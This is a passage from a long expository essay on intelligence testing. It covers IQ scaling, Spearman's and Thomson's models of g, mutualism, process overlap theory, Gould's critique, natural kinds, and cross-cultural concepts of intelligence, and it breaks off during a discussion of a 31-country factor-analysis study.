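In his 1939 scale, Wechsler kept the name IQ but dropped the quotient. He compared each person directly with others of the same age and expressed the difference in standard deviations. The average person still got 100. He set the 25th percentile at 90, which kept scores close to the ones testers were used to. In a normal distribution, the 25th percentile is about 0.67 standard deviations below the mean. Since that distance equaled 10 points, one standard deviation equaled about 15, which is the spread IQ scores have today.

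For a raw score *x*, in an age group with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, the conversion is

IQ = 100 + 15(*x* − *m*)/*s*.

Suppose a woman answers 40 questions correctly, and people her age average 30 with a standard deviation of 8. She is 1.25 standard deviations above the mean, so her IQ is about 119. On a scale with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, like the one American college entrance tests long used, she would score 625 for the same answers. Neither number is more correct. If the scores are normally distributed, she did better than about 89 percent of people her age on either scale.

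### How much the weighting matters

The numbers used for scores are pure convention, but test makers also decide how much each type of task counts, which can change who scores higher. Suppose person A scores 30 on verbal tasks and 20 on spatial ones, while person B scores 22 and 27. A leads 50 to 49 if the tasks count equally, but trails 70 to 76 if spatial tasks count double.

Reversals like this are common only among people whose totals are close. Take two tests with the same standard deviation and a correlation of *r*. A total that counts them equally and a total that counts the second one double have a correlation of

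(3 + 3*r*) / √((2 + 2*r*)(5 + 4*r*)).

If *r* is 0.5, a realistic figure for two parts of an intelligence test, this comes to 0.98. Even if the two parts were unrelated, it would be 0.95, because both totals contain the same two scores.

Replacing the tasks altogether makes more difference. Total scores on the major test batteries typically correlate at around 0.8, so about a third of people would get two IQs that differ by more than nine points. Someone who scores 135 on one battery is very unlikely to be below average on another, but a child who scores 72 on one could easily fall below a cut-off of 70 on another. Test makers' choices therefore matter a great deal for people near a cut-off but have much less effect on how people rank overall.

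The agreement between tests is partly the result of selection. Terman and Merrill reported in 1960 that they had dropped tasks with low correlations with the total score, even when those tasks were otherwise satisfactory. Curry points out that this was bound to raise the average correlation among the remaining tasks. Test makers also abandoned tests that failed to predict success, including the Davis-Eells Games, which its designers had hoped would be fairer to poor children.

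Test makers can select tasks that correlate only if some tasks already do. In 1916 Terman tried out about 40 new tasks alongside Binet's 54, and he discarded only a few for correlating poorly with the rest. This suggests he didn't produce the correlations by picking from a mass of unrelated tasks, though it doesn't explain why such varied tasks correlated.

### Hanson's New Intelligence Test

Hanson thinks tests can create the trait that they claim to measure. The New Intelligence Test that he imagines is supposed to answer the complaint that existing tests are too narrow and too academic. It has nine sections:

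1. Remember the names of people you have just met.
2. Solve problems in arithmetic and algebra.
3. Let a panel of ordinary people judge how likable you look.
4. Spend five minutes reading about a difficult idea, such as Rousseau's distinction between self-love and selfishness, then thirty minutes explaining it in writing.
5. Make small talk with a stranger.
6. Join a discussion of something you know nothing about.
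7. Carry out a six-step task after hearing the instructions once.
8. Play golf or tennis.
9. State your family's income.

Hanson expects the combined score to predict success at university and at work, probably better than IQ does. In this scenario, coaching companies flourish as people train to improve their scores. Parents exaggerate their income to help their children's scores, and then have to pay tax on the exaggerated amount. Average scores rise, which the country celebrates, and then fall again. Eventually, rival companies sell tests that claim to measure "NITwit", the supposed single ability, more quickly or cheaply.

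Hanson believes the same thing happened with intelligence. Tests reported several abilities as one number, so people thought the number must measure one thing. They thought of it as a quantity because the scores were on a numerical scale. They thought it was fixed for life because the tests were supposed to measure the ability to learn, and because some employers asked for scores from tests applicants had taken years before.

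The story doesn't depend on any disagreement over definitions, and it shows how people might come to *believe* in a single ability. But Hanson also says that NITwit would become a single trait in reality, which would require the nine skills to become correlated. That would depend on who got the training. Suppose golf and algebra scores are uncorrelated, each with a standard deviation of 10, and lessons add 10 points to both. If everyone takes the lessons, the scores rise but remain uncorrelated. If a random half of the applicants take them, the two scores will have a correlation of 0.2, because the people who had lessons tend to score higher on both. So if only some families can afford to prepare for a test, the test could create some of the correlation it is meant to detect.

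Spearman reported in 1904, a year before Binet and Simon published their first intelligence scale, that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others. IQ tests can't have produced that pattern, because they didn't exist yet, but schools or families might have.

### Looping effects and teachers' expectations

In a looping effect, classifying people changes them, and those changes alter what the classification describes. Curry imagines a woman, Kyra, who wants to be a great military strategist. She believes strategists are stern, so she practices being stern and finds that this requires controlling her emotions. Others of her generation do the same. The previous generation of strategists had been quick-tempered, but people who meet Kyra's generation come to think of strategists as calm, and the next generation practices calmness from the start.

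According to Curry, test makers narrowed IQ tests to abstract puzzles with one right answer, and schools and employers rewarded people who were good at them. Ambitious people worked on those skills, and the public increasingly took them to be what intelligence is. He thinks IQ scores do track a real pattern in people's abilities, but he objects to treating this pattern as the whole of intelligence.

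Psychologists have tested the first stage of such a loop in classrooms. In 1964 Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson gave an intelligence test at an elementary school in California and told the teachers that it could identify children who were about to bloom. They named about a fifth of the pupils, whom they had picked at random. *Pygmalion in the Classroom* (1968) reported that the named children had gained about 12 IQ points by the end of the next school year, and the others about 8. Almost all of the difference came from the first two grades. The named children gained about 15 points more than their classmates in first grade and about 10 more in second, but had no reliable advantage in the higher grades.

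The psychologist Robert L. Thorndike objected that the test did not work properly for the youngest children. One class had an average reasoning IQ of 31 at the start, which would mean the pupils could barely have understood the instructions. Gains from such a baseline are hard to interpret, and the effect came from the youngest grades.

Later studies found smaller effects. Stephen Raudenbush combined 18 experiments in 1984 and found an average effect on IQ of about a tenth of a standard deviation, or one to two points. The effect was larger when teachers received the false information before they knew the pupils, and it almost disappeared when teachers had known the pupils for more than two weeks. In a 2005 review, Lee Jussim and Kent Harber concluded that teachers' expectations do influence pupils, but usually only a little, and that these expectations predict later performance mainly because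 they are accurate. They thought the effects might be larger for pupils from stigmatized groups.

Labels can also change how adults see a child. In a 1975 experiment by Glen Foster, James Ysseldyke and James Reese, students training to be special education teachers watched a video of an ordinary fourth-grade boy. Those told he was emotionally disturbed rated him more negatively than those told he was normal. The experiment did not test whether the label would have changed the boy.

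These experiments probably understate what an official classification can do. Researchers can't ethically persuade teachers that a bright child is hopeless, and telling teachers that a child will bloom is a much weaker intervention than putting a child in a separate class with easier lessons for years. The effect of a label also depends on what comes with it. Mülberger reports that doctors in Barcelona tested 420 children in 1908 to find the "feeble" ones, and parents were eager for their children to qualify because the city sent those chosen to subsidized summer camps.

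The evidence therefore supports causal construction of some differences in performance, but not the idea that teachers' beliefs create most of the differences between pupils. Where researchers have been able to measure the effect, it is modest.

### Longer histories of the concept

Several historians argue that the concept of intelligence is more recent than people assume. In *Naming the Mind* (1997), Kurt Danziger notes that earlier European writers wrote a lot about reason and the intellect, but did not usually think of them as a quantity for ranking everyone. The modern concept developed in the nineteenth century out of biologists' interest in how animals adapt, and schools that grouped children by age gave it a use. Ideas about men's and women's minds changed in a similar way. Writers had often described them as different in kind, with men thinking abstractly and women concretely, but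 after Galton they more commonly said that women had less of the same ability.

John Carson's *The Measure of Merit* (2007) compares France and the United States. In Mülberger's summary, intelligence appealed to Americans because it seemed to reconcile democracy with selection by merit, since anyone could in principle score well. France already had selective schools that produced and justified an elite, and it made less use of the test Binet invented there.

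In *A History of Intelligence and "Intellectual Disability"* (2011), C. F. Goodey argues that Europeans used to rank one another by honor, which came with birth, and by grace, the sign of God's favor, and that intelligence later took over much the same role. He also denies that the people once called idiots were the same group that psychologists now diagnose with intellectual disability.

These histories make it hard to believe that the modern concept of intelligence was inevitable, but they are weaker evidence about the abilities themselves. Curry thinks that people noticed for thousands of years, without scientific instruments, that some of them were smarter than others. Goodey would reply that this reads a modern idea back into the past. But even if people in the twelfth century had no such concept, some of them must have been quicker than others to learn a language or spot a flaw in a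 plan.

### Contingent origins and real quantities

Something with an accidental history can still measure a real quantity. The barometer came out of attempts to explain why pumps could not suck water up from wells more than about ten meters. In 1643 Evangelista Torricelli tried mercury, which is much heavier, and it stood about 76 centimeters high in a glass tube. If miners had never needed deep pumps, people might have discovered air pressure later or measured it in another way, but the air would have weighed the same. When Florin Périer carried a tube of mercury up a mountain in 1648, the column fell, as it should if less air was pressing down on the mercury.

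The history of intelligence tests shows that people could have had a different concept and a different scale, and it often explains why they got the ones they did. It doesn't establish whether the tests measure something that exists independently of them, as a barometer measures air pressure. But it does rule out some of the evidence people might offer. Test makers set the average IQ at 100, and they are at least partly responsible for the normal curve and the equal average scores of the sexes. Older children pass more items, but this is also poor evidence because Binet rejected tasks on which they didn't. Terman's retests are better evidence. When he tested children again two to five years later, most of them had nearly the same IQ as before. His choice of tasks and standards could not by itself guarantee that the same children would do well the second time.

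## What correlations between test scores show

An IQ combines answers to questions about words, numbers, shapes and memory. Psychologists routinely find that scores on tests of these abilities all correlate positively with one another, a pattern called the positive manifold. This shows that the abilities are related, so an IQ is not an arbitrary total, like a person's shoe size added to the number of languages they speak. If the abilities were unrelated, each pair of tests would be about as likely to have a negative correlation as a positive one. Ten tests make 45 pairs, and the chance that all 45 correlations would be positive is roughly one in 35 trillion.

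Test makers have strengthened the positive correlations between test scores by dropping tasks that correlated poorly with the rest. But *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) reports that the correlations appear in a variety of populations and don't depend on the exact nature of the tasks. Psychologists also couldn't have produced them by agreeing on a definition, because calling both vocabulary and mental rotation "intelligence" doesn't make people who are good at one good at the other.

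The correlations alone don't show what causes them, though. People might have one ability that they use in every test, many abilities that overlap, or separate abilities that help each other grow.

### How researchers extract *g*

Spearman thought each test score had two parts, one due to *g* and one due to whatever was peculiar to the test, including luck. A test's *loading* is its correlation with *g*. If two tests share only *g*, the correlation between them is the product of their loadings. For example, if the loadings are 0.8 for vocabulary, 0.7 for arithmetic and 0.6 for pattern puzzles, the correlations are 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 and 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42.

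Researchers know only the correlations and have to work backward. Call the three loadings *a*, *b* and *c*, so that *ab* = 0.56, *ac* = 0.48 and *bc* = 0.42. Multiplying the first two correlations and dividing by the third leaves *a*², which gives

*a* = √(0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42) = √0.64 = 0.8.

The same method gives loadings of 0.7 and 0.6 for the other two tests. The square of a loading is the share of that test's variance that *g* accounts for, which here is 64, 49 and 36 percent.

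So far this is only arithmetic. Researchers can find loadings to match almost any three positive correlations, so their success is no evidence for Spearman's theory. With a fourth test, the theory can fail. If memory for digits has a loading of 0.5, the full table should be:

| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Patterns | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | – | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Arithmetic | 0.56 | – | 0.42 | 0.35 |
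| Patterns | 0.48 | 0.42 | – | 0.30 |
| Digits | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | – |

Vocabulary and arithmetic correlate with patterns at 0.48 and 0.42, and with digits at 0.40 and 0.35, so the ratio between the two columns is the same in both rows. Every other pair of columns also has a constant ratio. Psychologists called such a table a perfect hierarchy, and Spearman showed that a general factor would produce one, provided that no smaller group of tests shared anything beyond that factor.

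Some tests have something in common beyond what all the tests share. For example, vocabulary correlates more strongly with reading comprehension than with mental rotation. Researchers therefore extract several narrower factors, such as verbal and spatial ability. These factors are also correlated, and researchers extract *g* from the correlations among them.

### The same correlations without a general ability

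In 1916 the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that a nearly perfect hierarchy could arise without any general factor. In a simple example, the mind has 10,000 small elements, each of which works better in some people than in others. How well one element works in a person is unrelated to how well the others work. A test score is the sum of the elements the test draws on. Vocabulary draws on a random 64 percent of them, arithmetic on 49 percent and patterns on 36 percent.

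Vocabulary then uses 6,400 elements and arithmetic uses 4,900. By chance they will share about 49 percent of the 6,400, or 3,136. The correlation between the two tests is the number of shared elements divided by the square root of the product of the two totals:

3,136 / √(6,400 × 4,900) = 3,136 / 5,600 = 0.56.

The same calculation gives 2,304 / 4,800 = 0.48 for vocabulary and patterns, and 1,764 / 4,200 = 0.42 for arithmetic and patterns. Both exactly match the correlations that Spearman's theory produced, and adding a digits test that drew on 25 percent of the elements would give the remaining correlations in the table. About 1,100 elements are in all three tests by chance, but in a battery of twenty such tests, probably no element would be in every test.

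In his own example, Thomson gave two tables of correlations between ten tests, one of which contained no general factor. He reported an average difference of 0.016 between the two tables. A researcher would have had to test more than 1,000 people to reduce chance errors to about that size. Spearman had proved that a general factor produces a hierarchy, but it didn't follow that a hierarchy must come from a general factor.

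More data of the same kind wouldn't show whether Spearman's or Thomson's model is right. *Measuring mental capacity*, which works out how to fit Thomson's model to real scores, calls the two models "statistically indistinguishable" even though they imply very different things about the brain. According to *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* (Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn, 2009), Thomson realized as early as 1914 that the data didn't require Spearman's interpretation. *Guest Editors' Introduction to The Special Issue "Network Psychometrics in Action"* (Marsman and Rhemtulla, 2022) is therefore mistaken in saying that the fundamental idea of *g* went unchallenged for almost a century.

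Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, argues that Thomson's model restates Spearman's ideas from a different starting point, and notes that Thomson never claimed to describe how the mind physically works. The argument is partly right, because the total of a person's 10,000 elements behaves statistically just as *g* does. Its correlation with the vocabulary score is √0.64 = 0.8, which is the loading that Spearman's method gives. But two people can have the same total while having quite different elements in good order, whereas on Spearman's theory people with the same *g* have the same amount of one thing.

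Jensen and the psychologist Hans Eysenck raised three other objections. Some very narrow tests have high loadings, although a narrow test should draw on few elements. Repeating digits forward and backward seem like similar tasks but correlate only modestly, while some seemingly unrelated tasks correlate strongly. Brain damage can destroy one ability while sparing the others, whereas losing widely shared elements should weaken many abilities at once. The brain damage objection is the most serious, but even it counts mainly against the assumption that tests draw on elements at random. The other two rely on judging how many elements a task needs by its appearance.

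### Abilities that help each other grow

Van der Maas and his colleagues proposed a different explanation, which they call mutualism. In their analogy, researchers study several small lakes and find that the good ones are better in every respect, from water quality to the variety of plants and animals. The researchers could look for a general factor of lakes, but a biologist would more likely look at how the parts of each lake support one another.

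Abilities may do the same. A child with a better short-term memory finds it easier to develop good strategies, and good strategies make her memory more efficient. Van der Maas and colleagues describe the growth of each ability *x*ᵢ with the equation

d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *a*ᵢ*x*ᵢ(1 − *x*ᵢ/*K*ᵢ) + *a*ᵢ Σⱼ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ*x*ᵢ/*K*ᵢ,

where the sum covers all the other abilities. The first part describes an ability growing on its own: it rises at a speed set by *a*ᵢ and levels off at *K*ᵢ, a limit that depends mainly on biological resources. The second part is the help that it gets from the other abilities, and *M*ᵢⱼ is how much ability *j* helps ability *i*. Growth stops when

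*x*ᵢ = *K*ᵢ + Σⱼ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ,

so each ability ends up at its own limit plus a boost from the others.

If a child has just two abilities, memory and language, each with a limit of 3, and each *M* is 0.5, both abilities settle at 6, because 6 = 3 + 0.5 × 6. If another child has a limit of 4.5 for memory and 3 for language, her memory settles at 8 and her language at 7. Her language ends up higher than the first child's, even though their limits for language are the same, because her better memory raises it. Across many children whose two limits are unrelated, the final abilities would have a correlation of 0.8.

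The researchers simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each. When the limits were unrelated and the abilities didn't help each other, the scores were uncorrelated. When the limits were correlated, as they would be if everyone had a single underlying resource, the scores had correlations of about 0.5 and one factor fitted them well. The results were about the same when the limits were unrelated but every *M* was 0.05. The pattern held even when some abilities hindered others, as when practicing chess leaves less time for everything else.

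In this model, one person can do well overall because of an exceptional memory, another because of a gift for language, and a third because nothing held him back. The model also explains why tests in the first three years of life barely predict scores at 18, since such young children's abilities have not yet had time to affect one another.

### A bottleneck that many tests share

In 2016, Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed process overlap theory, which is closer to Thomson's model but identifies some of the elements. In this theory, people use specific processes for specific material, such as words or shapes, and executive processes for many kinds of test. The executive processes keep their attention on the task and block distractions. Kovacs and Conway (2019) stress that there are several executive processes and that none has to be involved in every test. If one test requires processes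 A and B, another B and C, and a third A and C, every pair of tests shares a process, but no process is common to all three.

The theory also differs from Thomson's in how the processes combine. He added them up, so a strength could make up for any weakness. Kovacs and Conway allow this within a domain, such as spatial processing, but not between domains. The probability of solving an item is the product of the probabilities of getting through each domain that it involves:

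*P* = Π 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)), where *s* = Σ *a*(*θ* − *b*).

Here *θ* is the person's level on a process, *b* is the difficulty of the item and *a* is how sharply the item separates stronger people from weaker ones. The formula sums over the processes within each domain and multiplies across domains.

Suppose a woman has a 0.5 chance of meeting a puzzle's executive demands and a 0.9 chance of meeting its spatial demands. She must meet both to solve it, so her chance of solving it is 0.45. Perfect spatial skill would raise this only to 0.5. For a man with the same spatial skill but a 0.95 chance of meeting the executive demands, perfect spatial skill would raise the chance from about 0.86 to 0.95, nearly twice as large a gain. Weak executive processes lower a person's performance on every kind of item, while people with strong executive processes differ mainly in their specific skills. This would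 explain why test scores correlate more strongly among people with low scores than among people with high ones, which Spearman's theory does not predict by itself.

It would also explain why repeating digits backward has a higher loading on *g* than repeating them forward. Both tasks use memory, but reversing the digits requires more control of attention.

### Recent tests of the explanations

Since all these theories predict positive correlations, researchers have looked for other differences, such as how well each model fits the data. In 2019 Kees-Jan Kan and colleagues reported that a network of directly connected abilities fitted scores on a Wechsler test better than a model with *g* did. Dennis McFarland objected in 2020 that they had fitted the network to partial correlations, which remain between two tests after allowing for all the others, but the *g* model to ordinary correlations.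 When he tried both models on both kinds, the network fitted the partial correlations better and the *g* model fitted the ordinary ones better. A better fit is therefore weak evidence that a theory is true.

Following children as they grow is more informative. In *A comparison of latent variable (g-Factor) and mutualistic network models*, Hofman, Kievit and colleagues (2024) point out that in Spearman's theory, development comes from changes in *g* itself. Mutualism predicts that children who start with larger vocabularies will later gain more in reasoning, and that children who start with better reasoning will gain more in vocabulary. Kievit and colleagues tested 227 children four times between the ages of about five and eight and found support for mutualism, as they had in an earlier study of adolescents and young adults. Xuezhu Ren and colleagues have since tracked elementary school children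 over several years and found a similar result for reasoning and the learning of associations, according to PsyPost's *Reasoning and memory skills build on each other in growing children*.

These studies only observed children, so something the researchers did not measure, such as attentive parents, could have affected both abilities. Experiments have given mutualism less support. In a 2016 review of training studies, Monica Melby-Lervåg, Thomas Redick and Charles Hulme found no convincing evidence that practicing working memory tasks improves reasoning. A defender of mutualism can reply that a few weeks of computer exercises are a poor substitute for years of growing up, but if the help that abilities give each other is as important as the theory requires, experiments eventually have to detect it.

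Tests of process overlap theory have had mixed results. *How Executive Processes Explain the Overlap* (2021) attributes about half of the overlap between working memory and reasoning to executive processes. But *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory* (2021) reports that reasoning correlates only weakly and inconsistently with specific executive processes, such as switching between tasks, and more strongly with general speed. *Do Executive Attentional Processes Uniquely or Commonly Explain Psychometric g* (2021) also failed to find the pattern the theory predicts.

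One problem is that nobody has a reliable list of executive processes or good tests of them. Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021), in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, reanalyzed three earlier datasets, from 243, 234 and 945 people, and found that the data did not match a simulation based on their theory. They mostly blamed the methods of the earlier studies. They may be right, but the theory is hard to refute when its central processes are so hard to measure.

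Experiments have not yet shown which explanation is correct, and each could be partly true. Children might differ in some general resource, such as the speed of their nerve cells, and also have abilities that help each other grow.

### Cause or index

The theories also disagree about what kind of thing *g* is. In a *reflective* model, the latent variable causes the scores, as the temperature of a room causes the readings on several thermometers. In a *formative* model, the scores make up the variable. For example, researchers determine people's socioeconomic status from their income, education and occupation; the status does not cause their income.

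The difference matters when something changes. If *g* is a cause and a treatment raises it, scores on every test with a loading should rise. If *g* is the average of three tests and a girl improves her vocabulary score by 15 points, the average rises by 5 and her arithmetic may stay as it was. (On mutualism her arithmetic might improve too, but because of her vocabulary and not because of the average.)

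Spearman's theory is reflective, meaning that *g* causes test scores, so it implies that *g* exists whether or not anyone gives a test. Mutualism and process overlap theory make *g* formative, meaning that it is a summary of the scores. In *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously* (2014), Han van der Maas, Kees-Jan Kan and Denny Borsboom compare *g* to the Dow Jones Industrial Average, which summarizes share prices but doesn't make the economy grow. They argue that if mutualism is correct, looking for a gene or brain area for *g* is as pointless as looking for the location of health in the body. Working memory, by contrast, may well depend on identifiable processes in the brain.

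A reflective model also allows researchers to replace one good test with another, while in a formative model changing the tests changes what the index is. The three psychologists would choose tests for practical reasons, mainly how well they predict success at school and work, and suggest that an index could even include the number of books a person owns. Hanson included family income in his imaginary test to make the test absurd, but on this view income might belong there. The psychologists conclude that intelligence, understood as an index, "is whatever IQ-tests measure", a definition that psychology students usually learn to regard as silly.

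Their conclusion holds only if mutualism or something like it is true, and even then it applies to *g*, not to everything people call intelligence. It also seems to overstate how much the choice of tests matters in practice. Kovacs and Conway, who likewise regard *g* as an index, cite a 2004 study by Wendy Johnson and colleagues in which the general factors from different, sufficiently varied batteries were virtually identical. Supporters of a reflective *g* can also claim this result, because different measures of the same thing should agree. But Thomson's model predicts it too, since two large random samples of the same elements will give nearly the same total.

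### Gould's charge of reification

The paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould made the best-known attack on *g* in *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981). He accused Spearman and his followers of reification, or treating an abstraction as a thing. He argued that they had calculated a number that summarized correlations and then talked as though they had found something in people's heads.

Gould pointed out that five things had all increased over the same ten years: his age, the population of Mexico, the price of Swiss cheese, the weight of his pet turtle and the distance between galaxies. A factor analysis would find a strong general factor in these figures, but nobody would take it for a real entity. He also argued that *g* depends on the method of analysis. Thurstone had used another method and described test scores with several separate abilities and no general factor. Both descriptions could fit the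 same correlations.

Jensen replied in a 1982 review that what Gould called reification was ordinary scientific practice, since scientists posit things they can't observe directly, such as genes and quarks, to explain what they can. Carroll, who reanalyzed more than 460 sets of test scores, answered the point about method by arguing that if researchers describe the scores with several abilities and let those abilities correlate, they usually do, and a general factor emerges again from their correlations.

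Carroll's answer shows that changing the method doesn't make the correlations go away. Jensen's is less convincing, because scientists can posit causes that don't exist, as they did with the ether that was supposed to carry light. Jensen himself seems to have been undecided about *g*. Kovacs and Conway quote him describing it as "a source of variance in performance", which is a causal claim, but van der Maas and colleagues note that he elsewhere allowed that it might not correspond to any single process.

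Gould was therefore right that extracting a factor doesn't establish a cause. But his turtle and cheese examples don't show that a factor means nothing. Their figures rose together because all of them were growing over time, and the correlations between mental tests also need an explanation. If Gould's charge is correct, psychologists made a mistake about *g*, but it doesn't follow that society made *g*, just as astronomers' mistakes about canals on Mars didn't make the canals a social construct.

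### Natural kinds and bridge models

Philosophers also ask whether general intelligence is a *natural kind*, a grouping such as gold that matches divisions in nature and doesn't just suit our purposes. Serpico (2018) argues in *What kind of kind is intelligence?* that general intelligence is not one.

He first considers the idea in its strongest form, using the philosopher Richard Boyd's account of kinds. According to Boyd, the members of a kind needn't all share an essential property. Tigers form a kind even though some lack stripes, because a mechanism makes their typical properties tend to occur together. For intelligence, the properties would include test performances, the mental processes behind them and their biological basis, and the mechanism would have to be *g*.

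But correlations alone can't show that *g* is a mechanism. Serpico points out that two people can have the same low IQ for different reasons, such as an inherited disorder in one and a head injury or poor schooling in the other, and that they may be weak at different things. If no single mechanism connects their cases, IQ refers only to a set of properties. He thinks researchers would do better to study specific processes. He suggests that looking for genes for general intelligence is like looking for genes for how fast an animal escapes predators, instead of genes for the traits that make it fast.

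The different causes of low scores don't prove Serpico's case. Infections, poisons and injuries can all cause kidney failure, yet kidneys are real organs with a function. A supporter of *g* could likewise say that disease and bad schooling damage the same mechanism. Serpico's argument requires that no such mechanism exists, and he accepts that this is an empirical question. His conclusion therefore depends on the strength of the evidence against a reflective *g*, which is still in dispute.

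Curry takes a more favorable view of *g* in *g as Bridge Model* (2021), although he agrees that it poorly describes both what people ordinarily mean by intelligence and how the brain works. It leaves out kinds of everyday intelligence that the tests don't capture, and details of the brain that don't help explain the kinds they do. He argues that these omissions make *g* useful, because its role is to represent the connection between everyday intelligence and the brain. Similarly, wind chill doesn't fully describe the weather or how people feel, but it relates wind and temperature to feeling cold.

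Curry holds elsewhere that everyday intelligence depends partly on which problems an interpreter thinks worth solving. So on his view, social judgments help determine one of the two things a bridge model connects, but they don't determine whether people who are good at vocabulary tests also tend to be good at puzzles.

### Why an index need not be a social construct

Even if Serpico is right that *g* is not a natural kind, it doesn't follow that *g* is a social construct, because many things are neither. Mud is a mixture of soil and water in any proportions, with no essence and no mechanism that keeps its properties together, yet it existed before there were societies. An antelope's escape speed may not be a natural kind either, but it depends on the animal's muscles, lungs and reactions, not on anyone's agreement.

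Being an index doesn't make something a social construct, for a similar reason. People chose the formula for body mass index, as they chose the IQ scale, but nobody's weight or height depends on the formula. The average height of the people in a room is a fact even if nobody works it out, so Kovacs and Conway go too far when they say that a formative variable would not exist without measurement.

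On the formative view, the choice of what goes into *g* is partly a matter of convention, but that choice doesn't change the abilities or their correlations. The view doesn't show that social practices produce the correlations, or that the abilities consist partly of social relations.

Under mutualism, social practices could produce some of the correlations, because how much one ability helps another may depend on how people teach. A large vocabulary helps children who learn arithmetic from written problems in school, but it may help much less if they learn to calculate by trading in a market. In the equation, *M* would be larger in the school than in the market, and so would the correlation between vocabulary and arithmetic. The apparent unity of intelligence would then be causally constructed to some extent.

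## What comparisons between cultures, generations and schooling show

If everyone tested went to a similar school, the correlations between their scores can't show how much schooling contributed to those correlations. To find out, researchers need to study people who grew up differently. They have gone to villages in Zambia and Kenya, compared children of almost the same age who started school a year apart, and looked up the scores of conscripts born in different decades. This work covers both what people mean by intelligence and what they can do.

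### What people call intelligent

For a study published in 1981, Sternberg and three colleagues asked nearly 200 Americans at a train station, a supermarket and a college library to list behaviors typical of intelligent or unintelligent people. Other people then rated the behaviors. *Lay Definitions of Intelligence, Knowledge, and Memory* (Coane, Cipollini and colleagues, 2023) reports that the intelligent behaviors fell into three groups: problem solving, verbal ability and social competence. Social competence included admitting mistakes and being on time for appointments, which IQ tests don't cover. When Coane and colleagues asked 402 young American adults what being intelligent meant to them, the answers emphasized having knowledge.

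Shih-ying Yang and Sternberg reported in 1997 that people in Taiwan also thought of intelligence as including a general mental ability. But they added getting along with others, understanding oneself, and knowing when to show cleverness and when not to.

The psychologist Robert Serpell studied a Chewa-speaking community in Zambia, where he followed 46 children and interviewed 61 adults. The closest Chewa word to "intelligence" is *nzelu*. As Oppong (2020) explains in *Towards a Model of Valued Human Cognitive Abilities*, it covers wisdom, expertise and a cooperative kind of responsibility that includes paying attention, obeying and being trustworthy. When Serpell asked villagers to rank the children, they considered which ones an adult could send on a challenging errand, so a quick child who couldn't be trusted would rank low, according to Hunger for Culture's *Intelligence and Schooling*,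 a review of his book. As young adults, Serpell's participants ranked *ulemu* (respect and compassion) above *nzelu*.

*The organisation of Luo conceptions of intelligence* (Grigorenko, Geissler and colleagues, 2001) describes four words that Luo speakers in rural Kenya use for aspects of intelligence. It illustrates them with a boy who wakes up to find no food in the house. He shows *paro* (initiative) in recognizing the problem and *winjo* (comprehension) in working out what to do. He burns charcoal and sells it in town at a good profit, which takes *rieko* (skill), and he gives the money to his grandmother, which shows *luoro* (respect and consideration). Classmates, teachers and other adults rated 86 children on these qualities. Only the ratings for *rieko* correlated with scores on Western tests and with school achievement in English and mathematics.

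Part of the difference between these concepts may come from translation. The Chewa disagree with Western psychologists about what intelligence is if *nzelu* means intelligence, but if it means something closer to wisdom, they may just be talking about something else. English speakers would also hesitate to call a clever swindler wise. Oppong reports that African languages have no exact equivalent of "intelligence". But the Luo have one word for roughly what the tests measure and others for qualities the tests don't measure, and Americans at a train station also mentioned social competence. The difference between what ordinary people mean by intelligence and what the tests measure may be as important as the difference between African and Western concepts.

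These surveys support the claim that people could have had a different concept of intelligence, because some people do. The American psychologist Russell Warne doubts that they reveal anything about intelligence itself. He and Cassidy Burningham write that by the same logic, widespread belief in elves would be evidence for elves (reproduced on Hypothesis, 2019, a website for annotating papers). This is a good reply to anyone who infers from a survey how the mind works, but not to someone who thinks that being intelligent partly means being good at what people value. On that view, intelligence is less like elves, which belief can't create, than like money, which exists partly because people accept it as money.

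### Problems worth solving

Curry describes intelligence as skill at intellectual problems that an interpreter thinks worth solving. Curry argues that people everywhere who call someone smart are judging that she solves such problems better than most, not speculating about mechanisms in her brain. Curry attributes cultural differences in which problems they have in mind to different ideas of success.

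One of Curry's examples is Usenge, a Kenyan village where many families don't particularly value Western schooling and some people refuse to take bookish children as apprentices. Suppose a girl there knows a great deal about herbal medicine but reads badly. A teacher from San Jose might call her unintelligent, while her uncle calls her intelligent. Curry thinks neither is wrong, because it is a fact that she is intelligent by her uncle's standard and also a fact that she isn't by the teacher's. Her skill with herbs is real whoever is judging, but it counts as *intelligence* only relative to a standard. He therefore rejects Sternberg's remark that intelligence "really is nothing in particular".

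Curry's account avoids the awkward result that an expert on Cameroonian medicinal plants becomes less intelligent when she flies to Toronto. On his account, she is intelligent by one culture's standard and perhaps not by the other's, wherever she is.

But the account has trouble explaining disagreement. If the teacher and the uncle met, they would probably argue, which would be strange if each were only applying a private standard. Curry could say that they are really arguing about which problems are worth solving. It is also hard to see obedience and sharing, which matter so much to the Chewa and the Luo, as ways of solving intellectual problems. He would have to define "intellectual" very broadly, or say that *nzelu* includes more than intelligence.

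### A general factor in 31 countries

What people value doesn't determine whether those who do well on one test also do well on others. To find out whether scores correlate in this way outside the West, Warne and Burningham (2019), in *Spearman's g Found in 31 Non-Western Nations*, gathered 97 sets of test scores from 31 countries, covering 52,340 people. They ran an exploratory factor analysis on each set, a procedure that derives the number of factors from the correlations. Before seeing the data, they chose two methods for deciding that number, so that nobody could accuse them of picking a method because it favored *g*.

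Of the 97 samples, 71 produced a single factor. The other 26 produced several, so the researchers looked for a general factor above those and found one in 23, bringing the total to 94. They couldn't carry out this second step in two of the remaining three samples, and in the third the result depended on which method they used. The first factor accounted for 46 percent of the variance on average, about as much as in Western samples.

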